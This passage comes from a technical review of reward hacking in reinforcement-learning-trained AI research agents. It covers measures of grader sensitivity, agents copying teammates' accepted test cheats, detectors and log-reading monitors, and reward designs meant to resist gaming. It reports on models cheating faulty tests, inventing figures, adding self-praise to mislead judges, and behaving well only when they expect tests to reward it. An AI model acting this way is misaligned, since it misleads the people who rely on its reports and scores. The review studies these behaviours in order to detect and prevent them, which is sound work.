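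grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it

If the copies used the style in 70% and 20% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies cancels out any existing bias toward that style, and any tendency to use a style just because it was recently described to the model.

The researchers measured several versions of o3 saved during an RL run without safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

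In one honesty test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the late version than in the early one. A model like this might behave well in a safety test only because it expects the test to reward honesty.

The researchers checked their measure on models with known habits. After Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, the model's grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The measure therefore seems to track the models' actual habits.

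The o3 results come from one training run, though, and the researchers did not repeat it with rewards that were harder to cheat. The growing gap shows that attention to the grader increased during RL, but any strong RL may cause this increase, even without faulty rewards.

According to Naboulsi's summary, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model by RL in 80 environments chosen because their scoring was open to cheating. The model's bad behaviour spread well beyond those environments, and monitors flagged its reasoning in 27% of episodes for trying to please the grader. Yet on Anthropic's usual automated audit and many of its standard safety tests, the model seemed as well behaved as before the training. The experiment gives stronger evidence that gameable tasks can produce a general habit of bad behaviour than observing a released model does. It doesn't show how strong that habit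 would be after ordinary training, because the researchers picked the tasks for their faults.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 pre-registered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code and fail the test, or report the task.

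Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which the system labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
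| Accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows of the table come from two experiments with different set-ups, so only the first two are directly comparable.

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission. When single agents were told in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and no such sentence. But a teammate's code also shows the agent how to pass an otherwise impossible test. When agents saw a cheat without the label or the sentence, 54 of 84 still cheated, so having a working method probably matters a great deal too.

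Seeing one accepted cheat affected models very differently. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases when it could see one, up from 9% when it could not, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is better evidence of honesty than a low rate of cheating flagged by a monitor, because the model openly followed the instructions rather than just avoiding detection.

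That result may not hold for other models from the same company or in other settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents trained to cheat passed the method to other agents through shared code. Vaid notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats in those experiments far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the open models hardly copied them, but to copy a cheat, a model must be able to make it work as well as be willing to use it.

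Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. For a team of research agents, this suggests checking a citation before it enters the shared notes, though Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

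The habit was also less persistent than the main figures suggest. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Cheating on the first problem spread from 11% to 30% of agents in three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

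## Tests that separate research skill from scoring tricks

A low rate of cheating shows that an agent follows the rules, but not that it can do research. An agent that never tampers with a test might still miss the filing that explains a manufacturer's loss. To find out whether training has improved an agent's research, developers need tests where learned tricks do not raise the score. Every such test has gaps, so developers learn more from a few tests with different gaps than from repeating one test.

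### New subjects and new benchmarks

The easiest test is to give the agent questions from another field, or a benchmark with different scoring. A trick that exploits one rubric or one judge should stop raising the score there. But a habit that earns high scores from model judges in general will transfer, as may have happened with AgentScope's agent.

A benchmark is more informative when it scores form and facts separately. In *FINDEEPRESEARCH*, Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025) asked 16 systems for reports on 64 listed companies, with a prescribed outline. Under fixed rules, reports could earn up to 42 points for having the right sections, subsections and tables. A separate accuracy score covered 247 items per report, from stock prices to interpretations of the news, and financial experts had verified the reference answers. Most systems followed the outline but often got precise information wrong.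 If training raised an agent's structure score but not its accuracy score, the agent would have learned to write something that looks like an analyst's report.

An agent can also transfer poorly to a new benchmark for reasons other than weak research skill. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that other teams had trained by RL to search the live web. On the paper's benchmark, FinanceGym, they had to search a fixed collection of articles instead. The best of the three, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 28.2%, while GLM-5, a general model with a simple search tool, scored 30.4%. The paper attributes the weak results to the unfamiliar tools and to the agents' habit of writing clean prose with few citations, which loses marks under the rubric. Changing the subject and the tools in separate tests would show which of the two changes an agent struggles with.

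### Blind reading by experts

Experts can compare reports without knowing which model wrote them or how the training judge scored them. They are likely to notice padding, stock disclaimers and a conclusion that doesn't answer the question, but less likely to notice an invented profit margin unless they check the company's filing. They may also be able to guess which model wrote a report if the trained model's reports are much longer than the untrained model's.

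Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in rubric judges with their CHERRL system, ran a small blind check of this kind. Two of the researchers read high-scoring answers from before, around and after the onset of hacking, in random order and without seeing the training step or reward. They marked the planted trick as absent (0), weak (1) or dominant (2). In five of the six runs, the average mark was higher after the onset than before. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, for example, it rose from 1.1 to 1.9. But every answer sampled from before the onset in that run already showed some trace of the trick, so a reader who saw only those answers could not have told a harmless habit from the start of a problem. The two readers agreed on 97% of marks in three runs but on only 57% in the run with the fixed format. They also knew which trick to look for, unlike readers of a real agent's reports.

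Expert time limits the size of such tests. If experts prefer the trained agent's report 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. The experts who vetted FinanceGym needed about 1.2 hours just to check each question and its criteria. At that rate, 100 comparisons would take about 120 hours.

### Tracing claims back to tool results

AgentScope's evidence-traceability score checks each claim against the stored tool results. This catches errors that a reader who can't see those results would miss, such as an invented margin that doesn't match anything in them.

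Xiao, Han and colleagues used two model judges to rate reports on 11 kinds of task, written by three models in the same system. Coherence and completeness averaged at least 4.68 out of 5 for every model, so those ratings hardly distinguished the models. Grounding ratings were more informative, averaging 4.61 on risk calculations but 3.33 on comparisons of a company's valuation with its rivals'. The tool for that comparison returned only a few rivals, and a weaker model filled in the rest of the table from memory. This fits the theory of invented data, which predicts poor grounding where evidence is missing.

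A claim can match a tool result that played no part in the agent's reasoning. The FinanceHarness system can add citations to a draft that lacks them, and it prompts the model to soften or attribute claims it can't tie to a source. Both steps help the reader, but they also make a report easier to trace even when the agent reached its conclusion before finding the sources.

The record of tool calls is still worth reading, because the final score may not show how an agent worked. When the researchers switched off a check on document addresses, failed page visits rose from 2.1% to 39.4%, but the final score barely changed. In this case the score held up because the model usually corrected its own mistakes, not because it used a scoring trick.

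### Changing the evidence

A developer can test whether the conclusion depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. Suppose the stored filings for the solar request show that a manufacturer's margin fell from 18% to 12%. The developer changes the second figure to 22% wherever it appears and has the agent write the report 20 times from each version. If 18 of the 20 original reports and 4 of the 20 edited ones conclude that the company's profits suffered, the conclusion depends on the filings. If the counts are 18 and 17, the agent is probably writing from memory or from a standard story about overcapacity. A second edit, to something irrelevant such as a head-office address, should not change the conclusion.

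This is the most direct test for the tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues describe, in which an agent searches and then ignores the results. It can also fail a good agent that notices the edited filing contradicts a news report, keeps its original conclusion, and explains why. A simple count would treat that as ignoring the evidence, so the edits have to be consistent across sources, or someone has to read the explanations. An agent that just copies the last number it saw would pass. To catch it, the developer could plant a false figure in an unreliable source and check that the agent doesn't adopt it.

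AgentScope's cache of tool results would make such a test cheap, but the team reports none.

### Questions whose answers arrive later

FinanceGym, released in July 2026, contains 400 questions of the kind an investment analyst might ask. Each question has a cut-off date, and the search tool hides every article published after it. The 2,464 rubric criteria are either pre-cutoff, covering facts the agent could have found, or post-cutoff, covering later developments that a good analysis might have anticipated. A judge gives each criterion 0 to 4 points, and a report's score is the share of the available points it earns.

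The agent can't look up the later events or influence them with its prose. A report can still gain points by hedging with a long list of possible developments, because some will come true and the judge gives 1 point out of 4 for a mere mention. Luck also affects the scores, as it does stock returns. The date filter doesn't remove what the model learned in training, either. The articles date from 2025, so the training data of a model released in 2026 may have included what happened next. Such knowledge can't have helped much so far, because the agents in the paper's main comparison scored only 5 to 13% on the post-cutoff criteria.

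The researchers used FinanceGym to separate the effect of training from the effect of tools. They kept the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed what surrounded it:

| Set-up | Overall | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with search only | 25.3% | 36.1% | 8.7% |
| Simple set of tools and instructions | 29.6% | 41.8% | 10.7% |
| Full FinanceHarness tools and workflow | 32.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
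| The same, after RL with GRPO | 32.8% | 46.2% | 12.1% |

Better tools and workflow added 7.1 points, and RL added 0.4. Some of the 7.1 points may come from presentation, because the system adds citations and the rubric gives full marks only to well-sourced claims. But the post-cutoff score rose by about a third, and adding citations can't by itself help a system anticipate events.

### What a gain of 0.4 points means

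The standard error of the 32.4% score is 0.8 points, twice the gain from RL. The uncertainty of the comparison is somewhat smaller, because both versions answered the same questions. The score also rose in all nine topics, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, an unusually narrow range for topics of about 44 questions each. The gain may therefore be real, but it is too small to matter to a user.

The small gain on FinanceGym is too little evidence to conclude that RL cannot teach research. The paper describes a single run on only 172 machine-written tasks and treats it as a refinement, not a main result. The small gain doesn't by itself indicate reward hacking either, because the paper's account of the run doesn't report how far the reward rose during training. A steep rise would make tricks the likely explanation. If the reward hardly moved, the training was probably too short or the tasks too few.

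The result does show that a developer could easily credit RL with gains that came from the tools. The final agent scored 7.5 points higher than the bare model, but about 95% of that gain was present before RL began. A fair test of training compares the trained and untrained models in the same system, with the same tools and instructions.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

These tests take time and outside judges, so developers would like cheaper signs of trouble while training is still running. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes one, the self-internalization gap, which measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric. The calculation runs as follows:

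1. Put the rubric C in the prompt with the question x, and have the model write ten answers, o.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the model assigns to each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same quantity for the same answer.
4. Subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average over all answers and questions.

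In symbols,

Δ = average of [ ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, C) ]

The gap is normally negative, because the model assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric. If the average is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.2, so a typical token is about 0.82 times as probable without the rubric. A gap that moves towards zero means that the model's answers without the rubric are becoming more like those it would write with the rubric.

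In the paper's four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise early in training will correlate strongly anyway, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising until the end or near it, while the gap stopped closing partway through. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models, the two peaks coincided for the 14B model and were 75 steps apart for the 32B model.

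Longer answers don't explain this. Answers grew 4.1-fold in the medical run with the weak judge and 2.8-fold in the one with the strong judge, yet the gap stalled in the weak-judge run. The target was also stable. With the rubric in the prompt, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, far above any score RL achieved without the rubric in the prompt.

The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing even though the trained model's final answers lost to the untrained model's when judges compared them without a rubric. The paper tested only models that answer without tools, and using the gap on research agents would raise another problem. If a solar rubric states that import duties caused most of the loss, a model that reads it can write that finding without doing any research.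 The gap would then show how close the agent had come to the right text, but not whether it could find the evidence for it.

### An agent that reads the training logs

CHERRL's developers also built a language-model agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking. It receives the questions, answers and scores from each training step, along with the rubrics, but not the clean score or any information about the planted bias. It can sample answers, count phrases and write its own analysis programs. In successful runs, it compares answers from widely spaced steps, forms a hypothesis, such as that the word "empower" is becoming more common, and then narrows down when the increase began.

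Wang and colleagues tested it on the six runs in which hacking had occurred. The reference range covers the onset dates from all 12 pairs of thresholds:

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
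| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent missed none of the six. Four of its answers fell within the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. The agent cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps, missed three of the six.

The false-alarm rate is unknown because every run in the test contained hacking. CHERRL also produced runs without hacking, including two in which a planted bias did not lead to it, and these would have been a natural comparison. False alarms are a real risk, since general coding agents given the same logs sometimes reported hacking far too early. One based on Claude Haiku 4.5 dated the medical self-praise to step 158, about 300 steps before the reference onset, and attributed it to growing length. A similar error during ordinary training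 could lead a developer to stop a healthy run.

All the planted tricks also leave a visible pattern in the text. An agent that invents a different plausible margin in each report leaves no repeated phrase to count, so the log reader would also need the tool results to catch it.

A third approach is to forecast hacking before training starts. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will become dominant under a given training recipe. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real training runs, but they tested it only on coding tasks.

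### Whether RL teaches ability or draws it out

An agent can pass all these tests without learning anything new from its reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model.

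*Spurious Rewards* suggests that random rewards can improve accuracy because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For this model, that included reasoning in code, which correlated with correct answers.

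Other researchers offered simpler explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi report that the model, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, and argued that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt. A follow-up by the original team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports their point. An irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt.

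Memorised answers can't fully explain why random rewards improve scores. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards, and not only on contaminated tests. They proposed that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never reasons in code.

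The newest experiment separates the model from the answers it trains on. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two saved copies of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main initial training and one from slightly later, after some more selective data. They trained both copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems:

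| Answers written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same material, so the difference came from the model. The best runs overstate the typical gain. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other fifteen averaged about 0.4. Identifying that run also requires the correct answers, which the random reward was meant to exclude. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is stronger evidence that training can draw out ability without feedback on correctness.

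Some evidence also suggests that RL can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. When trained with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, while Llama did not. This is not conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only a 15% chance of solving it in 16. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

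For a user, an ability that training draws out is still research skill. If an agent opened the company filings in one rollout out of five before training and now opens them every time, its reports are better, even though it was already able to open them. Whether training created the ability or drew it out matters more to a developer deciding what to credit for the improvement. The developer could train a second copy of the agent with random rewards to see how much of the gain depended on the rubric. They could also give the untrained agent better instructions to see how much of the gain required training.

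## Trials of rewards that are harder to cheat

When a test exposes a scoring trick, the developer has to change the reward. Researchers have tried changing the criteria, how the scores combine, or the reward an agent gets for admitting that it found nothing.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A model can exploit a fixed rubric by reusing a template. If most rubrics include a criterion such as "well organised", an agent that opens every report with a bulleted summary can earn that credit on every question, at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* makes the credit less certain by leaving a random share of the criteria, usually 30 to 50%, out of the reward at each step, while always keeping at least three. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the change adds almost no computation.

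All rollouts for a question must share one selection of criteria. Report A in the first section met every criterion of the invented solar rubric except the one about profits. Without that criterion it scores 2.0/2.0 = 1.00, but without the criterion about factory capacity it scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. If two rollouts produced this same report and were scored on these two different selections, GRPO would reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

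The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from two outside benchmarks. In the ordinary medical run with the 8B model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

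| Model | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout raised the late score by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. The largest medical gain is doubtful because another run of the same setting averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. Almost every other setting had only one run. The science gains are more convincing because they appear at all three model sizes. They were also largest on the criteria where a template helps least. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B model's pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria that require a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on criteria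 that require an example.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with dropout, and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have produced a better model than 600 steps with dropout, which ended near 53%. However, a developer can find that peak only by using the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

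The paper's mathematics may explain why the decline continues. Dropping half the criteria halves a report's average lead over its group, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the halving. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore still raises the reward on average, but less reliably. Suppose one report leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The researchers suggest that a model learns noisier gains more slowly, though they offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropping criteria should protect less well against a template that satisfies many of them.

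Rubrics also often contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria all reward clear headings, dropping each with a probability of one half removes the whole requirement only one time in eight. A second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group whole, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the paper's comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from the 4B medical setting, where the two runs with blocks scored 25.9% and 25.1% and the two without scored 23.1% and 26.2%, an average difference of less than a point.

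Dropping too many criteria also does harm. With 60% of them dropped, the 8B model's medical score late in training was slightly lower than with none dropped. Its score was also slightly lower than with none dropped under a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most, perhaps because these include the ones the model is learning to exploit.

### Rubrics that change during training

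Dropout never adds a criterion, so it can't penalise a fault that the rubric omits. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues let the rubric grow with the agent:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes the first criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent produces eight rollouts for the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight answers, their search records and the current criteria, then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a finding that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones penalise a flaw.
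4. A cheaper judge scores the rollouts, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. The system deletes any new criterion on which all eight rollouts scored the same, and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

If one of eight solar reports traced a manufacturer's loss to import duties, a new criterion could reward that finding from then on. The model that writes the criteria has an advantage over the agent because it has the results of all eight searches.

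There is little evidence that this catches cheating. The paper gives the example of copying text word for word from sources, which makes citations look accurate, but it gives no figures for how often the agent did this. The only direct demonstration used a single request for a literature survey and a model without tools. The starting rubric had one criterion, a mention of the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which became rarer than in a run with the fixed rubric when new negative criteria penalised it.

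The main experiment measured quality and found that adding new criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the initial criteria alone. The gap widened as training went on. Both versions beat random rewards, so the gains did not come merely from habits that any reward would strengthen.

Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, which they think may reflect the training judge's preferences. After 650 steps, they switched off a separate reward for citations because it had stopped helping. A comparison up to step 1,300 showed no loss, but the changing rubric alone did not keep citation quality from falling later, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350.

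Step 5 also leaves a gap when all eight rollouts use the same trick. A criterion against the trick gives them all the same score, so the system deletes the criterion. Keeping it would not help, because GRPO cancels a penalty that the whole group shares. The method therefore has to catch a trick while some rollouts still avoid it.

The final run took 70 days and 27,000 GPU hours, though the new criteria account for only part of that. A small open model can also do the judging and writing. In a run of 1,000 steps, using Qwen3-8B for both led to a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models.

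### Criteria against known tricks

Developers who already know the trick can write a criterion against it themselves. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the model learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no oddities such as long self-evaluation and that its last sentence be complete.

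Training the judge on human verdicts raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale up to 1. In one example, a user asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the added criteria, the model followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised the set and repeated it until the text broke off. With the added criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

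According to *AdvancedIF*, the two criteria solved the problem completely, but the paper bases this on a reading of sample answers and gives no count of how often the trick appeared. Still, self-praise did the most damage of the biases planted in the CHERRL experiments and was the last to appear, so including a criterion against it from the first step is a simple precaution. A model might still evade the criterion by praising its evidence, for instance by calling a source authoritative without checking it.

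### Criteria built from evidence

Vague criteria are easy to satisfy with invented material. An agent can meet "discusses the effect on profits" with any plausible figure, but "reports that gross margin fell from 18% to 12%" requires the correct figures. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of criteria written with a web search specified a fact, compared with 22% of those written without one.

Zhu and colleagues gather the evidence before they write the question. Starting from a topic in Wikipedia or a library of scientific papers, a language model proposes a broad question, retrieves documents, and splits the question into narrower ones. It keeps a narrower question only if it finds documents that help answer it, and it repeats this process up to three levels deep. It then works back up, turning the narrowest questions into criteria and combining them into one research request. Factual criteria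 keep their supporting documents, while criteria about reasoning or comparison have none. A second model checks whether the evidence supports each criterion and whether the request requires it, then revises or discards any that fail. About 10,000 candidates yielded 9,064 training examples.

For the solar request, this would prevent a rubric from demanding a figure that no available document contains. Such a demand rewards invention, because an honest agent can never meet it. But the method does not address false claims that no criterion mentions, so a report could state the right margin alongside invented claims. The main reported results are benchmark scores, which do not show whether the agent invented less.

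Training took about 750 GPU-hours. The paper reports that DR Tulu used 13 times as many, but DR Tulu's current figure of 27,000 is 36 times as many. The two projects used different chip types, judges and training data, and DR Tulu ran for 4,000 steps instead of 140, so the difference in GPU-hours does not measure how much better the criteria are.

### Credit for admitting that evidence is missing

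Better criteria do not help an agent whose search fails. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, the agent loses nothing by guessing. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a small search agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a credit for stating that it lacked enough information. The questions had known answers, and finding them required combining information from several Wikipedia pages. Some runs started from the bare model and others from a model that had first been trained to imitate 5,000 example searches.

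| Starting point | Credit for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Bare model | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Bare model | Adaptive | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After examples | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| After examples | Adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

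A credit of only 0.05 for abstaining made the bare model stop answering altogether. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains much of this. If seven of eight rollouts give wrong answers and the eighth abstains, the eighth gets the same advantage as a correct answer would, however small the credit. Early in training, when correct answers are rare and abstaining is easy, such groups push the agent towards abstaining before it has learned to search.

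The adaptive credit for abstaining depends on how often an ordinary trained agent answers the question correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured this rate, p, first and set the basic credit at 1 − p^γ. With their best setting, γ = 0.2, the credit is 0.13 for a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when the agent would be right more than about a quarter of the time. The system also lowers the credit when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less. For the agent that had seen examples, the adaptive credit cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28%, but correct answers also fell by 2.3 percentage points.

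Adding unanswerable questions to the training set instead had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the set, the bare model abstained on 52.2% of test questions, but the model that had seen examples abstained on only 1.8%.

*BAPO* (2026) gives a rollout a reward of 0.5 for answering "I don't know" only if no rollout in its group found the correct answer. To keep the agent from giving up early, the method switches this reward off when "I don't know" answers become too common.

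When a reward gives credit for abstaining, a penalty for effort adds a second incentive to give up. *SAAS* (2026) describes a trial in which a fixed penalty for search calls made the agent skip searches it needed, and its performance fell.

All of these trials used questions with a known answer, but an agent writing the solar report would have to admit that it could not find one manufacturer's margin and carry on with the rest. A developer could give credit for admitting a gap only when the log shows a serious search, so the agent would have less reason to give up early.

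### Rewards that make answers shrink

In a long answer, an agent can abstain silently by leaving things out. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with several rewards. The grounding reward was 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The rubric reward measured how much of the requested information the answer covered.

| Model | Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage | Claims per answer |
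|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Half of each | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B | No training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Grounding only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Half of each | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |

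When trained on the grounding reward alone, both models said less and covered less. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. The DeepSeek model also did worse on a separate test of using new information, where its score fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. Adding the two rewards together avoided this. Both models ended with better grounding than before training, and coverage improved greatly in the DeepSeek model and slightly in the other.

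The strict grounding measure penalises length as well as falsehood, because an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 12 claims passes 54% of the time and one with 36 claims passes 16% of the time. Longer answers therefore explain part of the apparent collapse under the rubric reward, and shorter answers explain part of the grounding reward's success.

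### Adding, multiplying and gating

Whether invented data raises a report's reward depends on how the reward combines analysis and factuality scores. Suppose an honest solar report omits a margin that the agent could not find and scores 0.60 for analysis, while a polished report fills such gaps with invented figures and scores 0.90. Each report has 20 key figures, and its factuality score is the share of them that the judge accepts. An additive reward is 0.7 × analysis + 0.3 × factuality. A gated reward equals the analysis score if the judge accepts every key figure, and zero otherwise.

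| Report | Analysis | Factuality | Added | Multiplied | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a stated gap | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Polished, 10 invented figures caught | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Polished, 2 invented figures caught | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Polished, inventions missed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Thorough, 1 figure misread | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0 |

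Under addition, the polished report wins even when the judge finds that half of its key figures are invented. Multiplication prevents this, but inventing two figures still raises the reward unless the judge rejects more than a third of the key figures. The gate removes the reward for any invention the judge catches, but not for those it misses. It also gives a thorough report with one honest mistake a lower reward than a mediocre report with none.

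A gate causes more trouble early in training, when most reports contain mistakes. If each of 20 figures has a 90% chance of being right, only 12% of reports pass. In a group of four, all four reports fail about 60% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. At 80% accuracy per figure, this happens in 95% of groups, so weaker agents get less training signal.

The gate also favours short reports. A report with three figures passes 73% of the time at 90% accuracy, so even with an analysis score of 0.30 it earns 0.22 on average. The full report, with an analysis score of 0.90, earns 0.11. An agent can double its reward by writing less, and the models in *From Refuse to Richness* wrote less under a strict grounding reward. That paper argues against multiplying by a strict gate for this reason, but its main results include no run with such a gate.

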